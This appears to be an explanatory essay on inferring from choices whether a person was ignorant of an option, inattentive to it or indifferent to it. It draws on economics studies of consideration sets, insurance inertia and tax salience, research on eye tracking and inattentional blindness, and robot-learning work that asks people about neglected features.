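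All of this depends on the assumption about unnoticed options. If $\Gamma(S)$ is her consideration set when $S$ is on sale, the assumption is

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad x \notin \Gamma(S)$$

One possible assumption is that removing an option a buyer doesn't consider won't change which other options she considers. This is reasonable for a buyer who doesn't know that she is missing anything. It also holds for one who decides sensibly which options are worth inspecting, because losing an option she had already decided to skip gives her no reason to inspect another. It can fail on a crowded shelf, where removing a packet she never noticed reduces the clutter and lets her see the one behind it. It can also fail if she infers something from a gap on the shelf, such as that the missing product is popular.

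Her preferences must also stay the same from one choice to the next. If the tea sold out on the first hot day of the year, she may have taken juice because of the weather.

The assumption has testable consequences. If removing tea from one set showed that she preferred coffee to tea, and removing coffee from another showed the reverse, no stable preference could explain her choices. But if someone's choices are fully consistent, the test can't show which options she considered, because she may have compared all of them or considered only the one she took. The commuter who walks past a stall that sells only coffee, for example, would still walk past if it closed, whether she had considered and rejected the coffee or never thought of it.

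### Choices that vary from day to day

Real buyers don't choose the same thing every time. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, explain this variation by inattention alone. Their buyer has a fixed ranking of the options and considers each with its own probability, then takes the best of those she has considered. The probability that she chooses $a$ from the set $A$ is

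$$p(a, A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a} \big(1 - \gamma(b)\big)$$

Here $\gamma(a)$ is the probability that she considers $a$, and $b \succ a$ means she prefers $b$ to $a$. To choose $a$, she has to consider it and none of the options she prefers to it.

Suppose a buyer prefers coffee to tea, but each morning she considers coffee with probability 40% and tea, independently, with probability 90%. She takes coffee on 40% of mornings, tea on $0.9 \times 0.6 = 54\%$, and nothing on the remaining 6%. An observer who only counted her choices would conclude that she prefers tea.

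Removing one drink at a time correctly shows which one she prefers. If the tea sells out, she still takes coffee 40% of the time, because tea never stopped her from taking coffee. If the coffee sells out, she takes tea 90% of the time instead of 54%. Losing an option makes her more likely to choose another only if she preferred the one she lost, so she must prefer coffee.

Softmax choice, fitted to the original figures, instead predicts that removing the tea would raise coffee's share from 40% to 87%, because it keeps the ratio of buying coffee to buying nothing at 40 to 6. Both models predict a 90% share for tea when the coffee sells out, so only removing the tea distinguishes them.

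With a third drink, the observer can find out how often she considers coffee without knowing her ranking. In their 2012 working paper, Manzini and Mariotti derive the formula

$$\gamma(a) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{p_0(a,b)\; p_0(a,c)}{p_0(b,c)}}$$

where $p_0(a,b)$ is the probability that she takes nothing when $a$ and $b$ are on sale. If she considers juice half the time, she takes nothing on 6% of mornings when the stall has coffee and tea, 30% with coffee and juice, and 5% with tea and juice. The formula then gives $1 - \sqrt{0.06 \times 0.30 / 0.05} = 0.4$ for coffee, which is correct.

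Manzini and Mariotti show that a full set of such choice probabilities fits only one ranking and one set of attention probabilities. To prove this, they assume that the chance of considering one drink doesn't depend on which others are on sale. If that chance could vary with the other drinks without restriction, the model would fit every possible pattern of choices and so wouldn't explain any of them.

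A less obvious assumption, that the buyer takes nothing only when she considers nothing, matters more for an ignored option. It excludes the possibility that she considers the coffee and decides against it. An observer can use the model to learn that she likes tea less than coffee, but every morning without a drink counts as inattention. The model therefore can't be used to test whether the commuter at the coffee stall was indifferent.

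### Prices that wake people up

Shops and insurers rarely remove options one at a time, but they often change prices. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) use buyers' responses to those changes to separate options buyers never considered from options they did not want.

In the simplest model, people already have a product, such as an insurance plan, which they keep if they do nothing. Most are "asleep" and keep it without looking at anything else, while the rest are "awake" and compare all the plans. A higher price for the current plan can prompt people who are asleep to start comparing, but a lower price for a rival can't, because they don't see it.

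| Price change | People awake | Awake people who switch | Everyone who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Current plan costs $100 more | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Rival plan costs $100 less | 20% | 60% | 12% |

Suppose 18% of customers switch to a rival plan when their current plan's price rises by $100, and 12% switch when the rival's price falls by $100. Both changes make the rival $100 cheaper relative to the current plan, so people who compare the two plans respond to both changes in the same way. If everyone were paying attention, the same share would switch in each case. The price rise must therefore have made 1.5 times as many people pay attention as the price cut did.

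For small price changes, the general formula is

$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the share of people awake, $p_0$ is the price of the current plan and $p_j$ that of a rival, and $s_0$ and $s_j$ are the shares of people who choose each plan. The bracket compares how the price of each plan affects demand for the other. With full attention, standard models of choice make the two effects equal and the bracket is zero.

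This gives the change in attention but not its level. The switching rates in the last column would be the same if 40% of people were awake at first and 60% after the price rise, and if 25% of awake people switched at first and 30% after either change. To determine the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everybody would wake up at a high enough price or that attention follows a particular curve as the price rises.

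A second model assumes that people consider each product with its own probability, and a third combines this model with the first. With ten products, the combined model uses only ten effects of price on attention to explain 45 pairs of price effects, so the data can contradict it in 35 ways.

However, the method detects inattention only when prices affect attention. If 80% of people never look at rival plans, whatever the prices, the two effects in the bracket are equal and the data look just like data from a population that considers every plan.

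### Checking the method in a laboratory

To test the method on real choices, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl needed to know which options people had considered. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection of ten goods at random prices, and more expensive goods were more likely to appear. One of each student's choices counted for real.

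The researchers then estimated the students' preferences without using information about what the screens had shown. The table compares these estimates with those from an ordinary model that assumes the students could always see all ten goods, and with those made using the screen information.

| Quantity | Ordinary model | Attention model | Screens known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one extra dollar on a good's appeal | −0.054 | −0.157 | −0.173 |
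| Appeal of one rarely shown good, compared with a standard one | −1.411 | 0.613 | 0.368 |
| Effect of one extra dollar on the chance of appearing | Assumed to be 0 | 0.133 | 0.15 |

The ordinary model's estimate of how much students cared about price was less than a third of the true value. Expensive goods appeared more often, so students bought them more often, and the model counted those purchases as evidence that high prices didn't bother them. The rarely shown good was the most appealing of the ten at equal prices, but the ordinary model ranked it sixth. The attention model's estimates were much closer on every measure, although they are imprecise for rarely shown goods. Fitting the attention model a second way gave an estimate of 1.465 for the appeal of the good that the ordinary model had ranked sixth, which is far too high.

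The experiment shows that the method can recover missing options from real people's choices. It is weaker evidence about inattention, because people didn't overlook the missing goods, which weren't on the screen, and because the researchers chose which goods to show using the same kind of formula they later used to analyse the choices. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use "attention", "awareness" and "consideration" interchangeably, so their method groups ignorance with inattention and separates both from indifference.

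### Why people keep the same insurance plan

Both problems matter in Medicare Part D, the American programme through which older people buy insurance for prescription drugs. They can choose from about 50 private plans and switch once a year, but anyone who does nothing usually stays in the same plan. More than 90% stay, even though the best plan for them changes as prices and their prescriptions change.

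They may have compared the plans and decided that a new one wasn't worth the trouble, or they may never have looked. In the invented figures above, only 10% switch. An observer who assumed that everybody compares plans would mistake inattention for a strong dislike of change. If people are as sensitive to price as the awake people in the table, the observer would overestimate the cost of switching by about $540.

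The reason people don't switch plans affects policy. Some economists have proposed automatically moving people into cheaper plans and letting them opt out. If people keep their old plans because they dislike changing, most will opt out. If they keep them because they aren't paying attention, they will stay in the new plan, but they will still have to get used to it.

When Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied their method to Part D, they found that people were highly inattentive. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring a negligible benefit on average, because for many people the saving would hardly make up for the trouble of adjusting. Moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits. Inattentive people could therefore still have had a reason to stay in their plan.

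In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) use a model with two stages. People first either pay attention or don't, and those who do then choose a plan. As a 2019 version of the paper explains, the researchers separate the stages by assuming that past events, such as an announced rise in the premium, affect only whether people look at their options. They also assume that the future costs of rival plans affect only which plan people choose, because people learn those costs only by looking.

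Some people also lose their plan and have to choose a new one, so the researchers can observe people who couldn't ignore the decision. These people overspent more than those who switched voluntarily. This suggests that voluntary switchers are unusually good at choosing plans, so researchers shouldn't assume that the people who stayed would have chosen equally well. The model therefore gives each person a level of "acuity", which affects how likely they are to pay attention, how burdensome switching seems to them and how well they choose.

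Using records from 2007 to 2010, Heiss and colleagues found that inattention was an important reason people stayed in their plans, and that switching costs also mattered, particularly for people with low acuity. In the 2019 version, policies that made people pay attention were at least as effective as policies that made switching easier. According to a summary of the 2016 version, removing all switching costs improved switching and overspending only moderately. Prompting people to look did not solve the problem either, because nearly a third of consumers still chose plans that increased their overspending.

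People were more likely to pay attention after a year of obvious overspending or when their plan got worse. They were no more likely to do so after developing a chronic illness that needed expensive drugs, even though the illness could make a different plan much better for them. This does not fit well with the idea that people pay more attention when they have more at stake.

The separation is only as reliable as the assumption that some event affects whether a buyer looks at other options but not how she chooses among them. Someone who paid heavily last year because of a gap in her coverage may start looking at other plans, but she may also have learned that she hates gaps in coverage. In that case, the event changes both her attention and her choice. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl avoid this assumption by letting the price of the current plan affect both, but they need others, including that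 the unobserved causes of attention are unrelated to those of taste. Both groups found widespread inattention, which is reassuring, though they studied the same market.

### A tax that shoppers already knew about

None of these methods shows whether an inattentive buyer had ever heard of the better plan. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, separated ignorance from inattention by asking people what they knew.

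Many American shops display prices without sales tax and add it at the till. When researchers put labels in a grocery shop showing prices with tax included, sales of the labelled products fell by about 8%. A survey had found that most customers already knew which products were taxed, so the labels gave them little new information. The best explanation is that shoppers had known about the tax but left it out of their decisions.

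Here people overlooked a drawback, so inattention led them to buy more. An observer who assumed they had the tax in mind would overestimate how much they wanted the products.

The survey is essential to this conclusion, since a fall in sales alone could mean that shoppers had just learned about the tax. Some doubt remains because the customers who can answer a question about tax may not be the ones who changed what they bought. A new label may also put people off for other reasons, such as making a product look more expensive than an unlabelled one beside it.

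### What dynamic models assume about beliefs

Which plan people choose also depends on what they expect to happen next year. Economists study such decisions with dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust explain what economists must assume to recover preferences with these models.

With softmax choice and $\beta = 1$, the observer can learn the difference in value between two actions from how often the agent takes each:

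$$\ln \frac{P(a)}{P(a')} = Q(a) - Q(a')$$

If someone switches plans 27% of the time, switching is worth 1 less to her than staying. But $Q$ combines her immediate reward with everything she expects later. Suppose that switching brings a hassle now, worth $-h$, and a chance $p$ of a saving worth 5 next year, which she discounts by a factor $\gamma$. If staying is worth 0, then

$$-h + 5\gamma p = -1$$

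| Her belief that she will save ($p$) | Discount factor ($\gamma$) | Hassle that explains her choices ($h$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

All three rows predict the same behaviour. If the buyer thinks the chance of a saving is 0.2 when it is really 0.8, an observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate will estimate the hassle at 4.6 instead of the true 1.9, and so mistake her ignorance for a dislike of switching.

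To get a single answer, economists need to know the buyer's beliefs, her discount factor and the reward for at least one action in every situation. They usually assume that her beliefs are accurate (rational expectations) and often take the discount factor as given. For the known reward, they choose an action whose value seems obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero from then on.

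This last assumption can do more harm than it seems to. Give every situation $s$ an arbitrary bonus $h(s)$ and change the rewards to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. The agent now gains the bonus for each situation she enters and loses it when she moves on. Over time the bonuses cancel, apart from the one for where she started, so she behaves exactly as before. Assuming the wrong reward for the known action can lead the observer to $r'$ instead of $r$, with a perfect fit to the data. The error comes to light when the probabilities of what happens next change, because the bonuses no longer cancel and the two reward functions predict different behaviour.

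Some newer methods work directly from records of what followed each action, so the researcher doesn't have to describe the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, since they treat what usually happened as what the agent expected. An observer using them could therefore rule out ignorance without writing down an assumption about what the agent knew.

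### When there is only one agent to watch

Most of these methods need kinds of data that an observer of one commuter doesn't have.

| Method | What the observer needs | Difficulty with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Removing options | Her choices from several overlapping sets of options | The observer may have to wait for things to sell out |
| Random consideration | How often she chooses each option, or nothing, from many sets | It takes many mornings, and her knowledge may change meanwhile |
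| Asymmetric price effects | Separate price changes for her usual option and its rivals | One person makes too few choices to reveal small differences |
| Attention prompts | Events that make her look without changing what she wants | She may experience only one or two |
| Tax labels and a survey | A way to draw attention to a fact, and evidence that she already knew it | Asking her what she knows also draws her attention to it |
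| Dynamic choice | Her beliefs, her discount factor and one known reward | Her behaviour alone doesn't supply them |

The first two methods describe a single chooser, so in principle they could apply to her. But they assume that her preferences and habits of attention stay the same across all her choices. Once she has bought a coffee, she knows about the stall, so the mornings before and after are no longer comparable.

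The studies of insurance and shopping make up for the shortage of data by combining observations of many people. An observer can use their results to estimate how common inattention is among people like the commuter, which is a better starting point than a guess. If such a study found that 80% of people on her street never considered the stall, the observer could use that figure as a prior, but would still need evidence about her in particular to tell whether she was one of them.

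## What further observation or question would settle it?

An observer who knows how many commuters overlook the stall still doesn't know whether this one does. Watching her walk past again adds little, since ignorance, inattention and indifference all predict that she will. The observer learns more by changing something that would affect her differently under each explanation.

| Test | If she was ignorant | If she was inattentive | If she was indifferent |
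|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her that the stall gives away coffee | Stops if she wants coffee | Stops if she wants coffee | Usually walks on |
| Remind her of coffee without telling her anything new | Walks on | Stops if she wants coffee | Usually walks on |
| Raise the stakes by adding a free breakfast | Walks on unless the news reaches her | Becomes more likely to think of the stall, if attention follows the stakes | Stops if breakfast is worth the detour |
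| Lower the cost by moving the stall closer to her route | Stops only if she now discovers it | Becomes more likely to think of the stall | Stops if only the detour had put her off |
| Change the situation by offering her a cup on the platform | Takes it if she wants coffee | Takes it if she wants coffee | Takes it only if the detour had put her off |
| Track her gaze | Probably hasn't looked at the stall or its sign | May have looked | Has probably looked |
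| Time her decision | Doesn't slow down | Doesn't slow down | Often slows down |

The simplest way to test whether she likes coffee is to offer her a cup on the platform, because she doesn't have to know about the stall or think of it. A reminder about the stall can show why she walked past, which the offer can't, because a reminder affects only someone who already knows the stall is there. Price tags that showed shoppers a tax they had already heard of worked the same way.

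Raising the stakes is harder to interpret. If she begins to stop at the stall once it also has breakfast, she may have thought of it for the first time, or she may have considered it every morning and decided coffee alone wasn't worth stopping for. High stakes also don't guarantee that people notice something. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed a gun in plain view on the dashboard, though they presumably cared whether one was there.

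### Remind her first, then tell her

In the earlier example, one walk past the stall lowered the probability that the commuter values coffee from 0.50 to 0.35. Suppose someone then tells her about the free coffee, and she believes it and remembers it the next morning. She may still leave the stall out of her plan, so she walks on with the same daily probabilities as before for someone who knows about it, 0.238 if she values coffee and 0.785 if she doesn't. If she walks past again, the probability that she values coffee is

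$$\frac{0.467 \times 0.238}{0.467 \times 0.238 + 0.849 \times 0.785} \approx 0.14$$

If a friend also points to the stall as she reaches it, she can't leave it out of her plan. The chance that she walks on is then 0.047 if she values coffee and 0.731 if she doesn't. If she walks past a second time, the probability that she values coffee falls to about 0.03.

If she stops instead, the probability rises to 0.66, whether or not the friend pointed. Someone who stops must have had the stall in mind, so pointing makes only a refusal more informative.

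Telling her about the coffee is a good test of what she wants, but it does little to separate ignorance from inattention as the reason she walked past the first time. It informs her if she didn't know about the coffee and reminds her if she did, so she could stop in either case. If she stops, ignorance is still about twice as likely as inattention to explain the first morning.

The observer can separate the two by reminding her first. Suppose a colleague walking beside her says "I could do with a coffee" just before the corner. The remark brings the stall to mind only if she already knows about it. The table shows how the explanations for her first walk change.

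| What the observer has seen | She didn't know | She knew but didn't think of it | She considered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first walk only | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| She then stops after the reminder | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| She then walks on after the reminder | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| She walks on after the reminder, then stops once someone has told her and pointed | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

If the observer had skipped the reminder and told her about the stall straight away, the final figure for ignorance would have been 0.54 instead of 0.76. The order matters because once she has been told, nobody can test whether she already knew.

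Real reminders and announcements can have unintended effects. The colleague's remark might make her look around and discover the stall. If she hears that a stranger is giving away coffee, she may suspect a catch, as people did in the experiments by Vonasch and colleagues. A refusal after the announcement would then show distrust, and the observer would be wrong to lower the estimate to 0.14.

### Does looking at something mean taking it in?

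An observer could track the commuter's gaze without telling her anything. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, reports that eye tracking correlates strongly with how well people understand their surroundings in many kinds of work. But gaze can mislead an observer, because people can look at something without noticing it, or notice it without looking directly at it.

People can look at something without noticing it. In *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* (2024), Hirschhorn, Biderman and colleagues put 60 people on the top deck of a virtual bus and paid them to track one of three bees. The bees flew in front of pictures on the bus stops, so anyone following them also looked towards the pictures. The researchers asked about the picture after each of 40 rides. Participants had gazed at the pictures for seconds, but on most rides they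 had not consciously seen them, even though they knew the question was coming.

People can also notice something without looking directly at it. In *Visual search for people wearing protective clothing in a forestial environment*, one of the 16 participants looked directly at the person in only 5.5% of the scenes that contained one, yet was about as fast and accurate as everyone else. People planning routes through mazes in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* kept their eyes on the centre of the screen but were still much more aware of some obstacles than others.

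Economists have run into the same difficulty when using gaze to infer which product features buyers ignore. In *Using eye tracking to account for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues studied people choosing between coffees with different prices and sustainability labels. Some labels that people seemed to ignore, judging by their gaze, had no effect on their choices. But price affected choices even among people whose gaze suggested they were ignoring it.

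Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013) compared where people looked with what they said they had attended to. The two measures often disagreed, but each helped the researchers estimate what people wanted. The researchers found no compelling evidence that people looked more at the attributes they valued more, so a brief glance at an attribute isn't a reliable sign that someone places little value on it.

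How much a person looks at something also depends on what else they are doing. In *The cost of dual-task walking*, people walking towards a series of targets looked at an upcoming one 1.2 times on average, but only 0.7 times when they also had a mental task. A distracted commuter may not glance at a puddle she would hate to step in. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) reports that when people teach robots using devices that restrict their view or movement, their gaze shifts towards monitoring the controls.

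The computer-mouse experiments by Ho and colleagues support a firmer conclusion. A participant who never uncovered a hidden obstacle can't have planned around its position, but uncovering one doesn't prove that the participant used it. A shop's website could similarly put each product's details behind a click, though nobody can hide a street this way.

### Asking what she noticed

The observer could also ask the commuter whether she noticed the stall. In a companion to their study of money on a tree, Hyman and colleagues put a signboard on a campus path and questioned people who had just walked round it. Of those who answered, 83% of the people not using a phone knew they had passed a signboard, compared with 63% of those talking on a phone. So people can steer round an object and be unable to report it moments later.

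Only 63% of the phone users agreed to answer, compared with 92% of the others. The people most absorbed in their calls were probably the most likely to refuse, so the true difference may be larger.

People who do answer tend to say no when they are unsure. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested 25,000 people. In their first experiment, a red line flashed up while people were judging the lengths of the arms of a cross. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When this group was told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% got it right. If those who had not registered the side guessed, and were right half the time, about 27% of the group had registered it.

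Asking "did you notice the stall?" will make some inattentive commuters look ignorant. A better question is one a commuter could answer only if she had taken the stall in, such as which side of the street it is on. But she has an even chance of guessing right, so the observer would need to ask several such questions to learn much about her.

### A robot that asks about the laptop

Merker and colleagues built this kind of test into a robot. Demonstrations alone reveal only the product of how much a person values a feature of a movement and how closely she attends to it, but directing her attention to the feature separates the two. In the earlier example, a value of 4 with attention of 0.5 matched a value of 2 with attention of 1. If a request raises attention to 1 in both cases, the products become 4 and 2. If the value is zero, the product stays at zero however closely she attends.

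The robot first decides what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the person's first ten demonstrations. Someone trying to keep the cup away from the laptop will hold it at a similar distance each time, while someone who isn't will sometimes pass close and sometimes far away.

A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who pursued every possible combination of features. This gave two reference curves for each feature, one for people who pursue it and one for people who don't. Suppose the variance of the distance to the laptop is typically 1 for the first group and 4 for the second. If the robot measures a variance of 3 in ten demonstrations, the person is about 49 times as likely to be in the second group. If it measures 1.5, she is about three times as likely to be in the first.

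This test can't separate inattention from indifference, because both lead to high variation. It only picks out the features worth asking about. To avoid asking about everything on the table, the researchers had a language model judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The robot left out the features the model judged irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork.

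The robot then tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns from both sets, it assumes that the person's values stayed the same but her attention changed. It therefore relies mainly on the new set to learn about the laptop and on the first set to learn about everything else.

### How well the requests worked

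The researchers first tested the method on simulated people who completely ignored one or two of four features: the distances to the laptop, the table and a bystander, and whether the cup was upright. With one neglected feature, targeted requests recovered the person's rewards better than requests about randomly chosen features. They also did better with two, though how much better depended on which two. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because movements that satisfied the other three aims tended to satisfy this one too, so neglecting it had little effect on what the robot did.

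They then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers scored the movements the robot preferred after learning, on a scale where 1 is the whole range between the worst and best available movements. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it showed its movement. The differences between conditions were statistically reliable ($F(2,22) = 14.94$, $p < 0.001$), but an improvement of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range.

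Most of the improvement depended on the reweighting. When the researchers left it out, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. So people's demonstrations may not have been much better after an explanation. The robot could make better use of them because it had reason to assume what people were paying attention to.

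Some evidence suggests that the explanations did shift attention. Participants overwhelmingly said they had concentrated on the named feature, and they became less consistent about the others. But they didn't all understand the request the same way. Some showed the robot how to work at a safe distance from the laptop, while others moved as far from it as they could.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers told participants to care about all four features, and reminded them before each condition. This was a sensible way to study attention, but it meant nobody in the experiment was indifferent. The results show that a robot can learn more from people who care about the laptop by directing their attention to it, but not that it would correctly identify someone who doesn't care.

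If a robot says it is unsure about the laptop and asks a person who doesn't care about it to focus on it, she may conclude that she is supposed to keep the cup away. Her new demonstrations could then mislead the robot, because they would look like those of someone who had cared all along. The language model doesn't solve this problem, since it estimates what a typical person would want. If she has an unusual reason to keep coffee away from the fork, the robot will never ask about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

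### Choosing between two movements

Demonstrating a movement again is hard for someone who already struggled to attend to everything. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers. Her answer follows the softmax rule with just two options, and the robot picks the pair that should let it learn the most about her values.

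Before asking anything, the robot corrects what it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps its estimates for the features the demonstrator attended to and assumes values near zero for those the language model judged irrelevant. For neglected features, it replaces its estimates with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible.

The coffee example shows why this helps. An observer who assumes that the commuter considered the stall puts the probability that she values coffee at 0.06, and has to see her stop three times before raising it above 0.50. An observer who discards the first walk as uninformative starts from 0.50 and needs to see her stop only once.

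A flat prior is too neutral if people attend more to options that matter more to them, because neglecting an option is then some evidence that they value it little. The best prior would lie between a flat one and one that treats neglect as indifference, depending on how often people neglect things they care about.

In simulations of a robot carrying a cup or a kitchen utensil, the corrected prior beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene with a stove, when the simulated person had neglected both how far the utensil was from a bystander and whether it pointed at the bystander. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did worse, so discarding misleading conclusions about the neglected features accounted for much of the benefit.

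The researchers then tested the corrected prior and the explanations with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task. Both improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants didn't clearly prefer having the explanations.

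The researchers skipped the detection step in this study by giving the robot the correct list of neglected features. The demonstrations came from a simulated person, and participants were again told what they were supposed to care about. The study is therefore good evidence that questions can fill a known gap in what a robot has learned, but it does not test indifference any further.

### What people lose sight of when a question names one thing

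Drawing people's attention to one feature may distract them from others. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated people who received an explanation based their answers only on the named feature. When they had neglected just one feature, the robot improved quickly and then got worse. It had learned that distance from the bystander mattered, but not how much distance to give up to keep the cup upright. One participant in the user study was likewise unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

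Learning what to look for can also draw people's attention away from other features. In *The training–discovery paradox* (Ogunseye, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), volunteers who had learned explicit rules for identifying a category looked 34% less often than untrained volunteers at features the rules didn't mention.

But naming a feature doesn't always narrow attention. Ryan et al. added cost to a set of choices about publicly provided healthcare, and people spent 22% more time looking at the other attributes. Perhaps having to weigh cost against the other attributes made people study them more carefully. If so, a robot could ask the person to weigh the laptop against the other features rather than to focus on the laptop alone.

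### Can a question create the concern it asks about?

Asking someone about the laptop might make her care about it for the first time. The observer would then learn what she wants after the question, which may differ from what she wanted during the first demonstrations.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found that asking people whether they intend or expect to do something makes them slightly more likely to do it. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something unasked, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 60%.

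Other estimates are lower. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, an updated review of health studies, found effects of 0.14 standard deviations for students and 0.05 for everyone else. The smaller effect would raise a share of 50% to only about 52%. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the paper by Wood and colleagues, concluded that the case for using such questions in public health is limited.

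Even the larger effect would only weaken the coffee test. Suppose asking the commuter about the stall has no effect if she values coffee, but makes her more likely to stop if she doesn't. An effect of 0.24 would raise an indifferent commuter's chance of stopping from 27% to about 36%. If she then stopped after someone told her about the stall and pointed to it, the probability that she values coffee would be 0.59 instead of 0.66.

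However, the average may understate the problem for a robot. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that is easy and socially desirable, and keeping hot coffee away from someone's laptop is both. The studies also asked people about their own plans, whereas a robot that says it is unsure about the laptop may imply that a careful person would worry about it.

An observer can check for this by also asking about something that shouldn't matter, such as the fork. If she starts steering round the fork as well, the request is influencing her, and her new distance from the laptop is weak evidence of what she values. It also helps to ask "Does it matter how close the cup gets to the laptop?", which makes it easier for her to say no than "show me how to handle the laptop" does.

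The observer can also learn from what she does later, when nobody is asking. If she keeps her own coffee away from her own laptop, she probably had the concern all along and left it out while teaching the robot. If she takes care only when the robot has just asked, she may be trying to please whoever designed it. She may also have had no view about the laptop until the question made her form one. In that case, the observer should use her new view to decide how the robot behaves from now on, but not to explain her earlier demonstrations.

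### When a question is worth asking

Questions take time and effort, but some take much less than others. Merker and colleagues compared the two groups who had received explanations. One group guided the robot arm by hand and rated the physical demand at 31.7 out of 100, while the other chose between movements on a screen and rated it at 3.8. Overall workload was also lower for choosing, at 17.4 against 24.2, but with 12 people in each group this difference could easily be due to chance.

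How much a question is worth depends on what the answer would change. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to bring the commuter a coffee, which gains 1 if she wants it and loses 1 if she doesn't. If the probability that she wants it is 0.35, the assistant does better not to bring one. If it asks and she answers honestly, it can bring coffee only when she wants it, for an average gain of 0.35. The question is worth asking if it inconveniences her by less than that.

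An assistant that wrongly assumed she had considered the stall would put the probability at 0.06 and expect to gain only 0.06 by asking. If an interruption does her 0.1 of harm, this assistant stays silent and never discovers its mistake.

Sometimes it is better to be careful than to ask. Suppose taking the cup round the laptop means a loss of 1, and passing close to it means a loss of 20 if the person minds. If the robot thinks there is a 0.35 chance that she minds, passing close has an expected loss of 7, so it should go round. Asking would avoid an unnecessary detour 65% of the time, which reduces the expected loss by 0.65. If the question itself means a loss of 0.65 or more for her, the robot should go round without finding out whether she was inattentive or indifferent.
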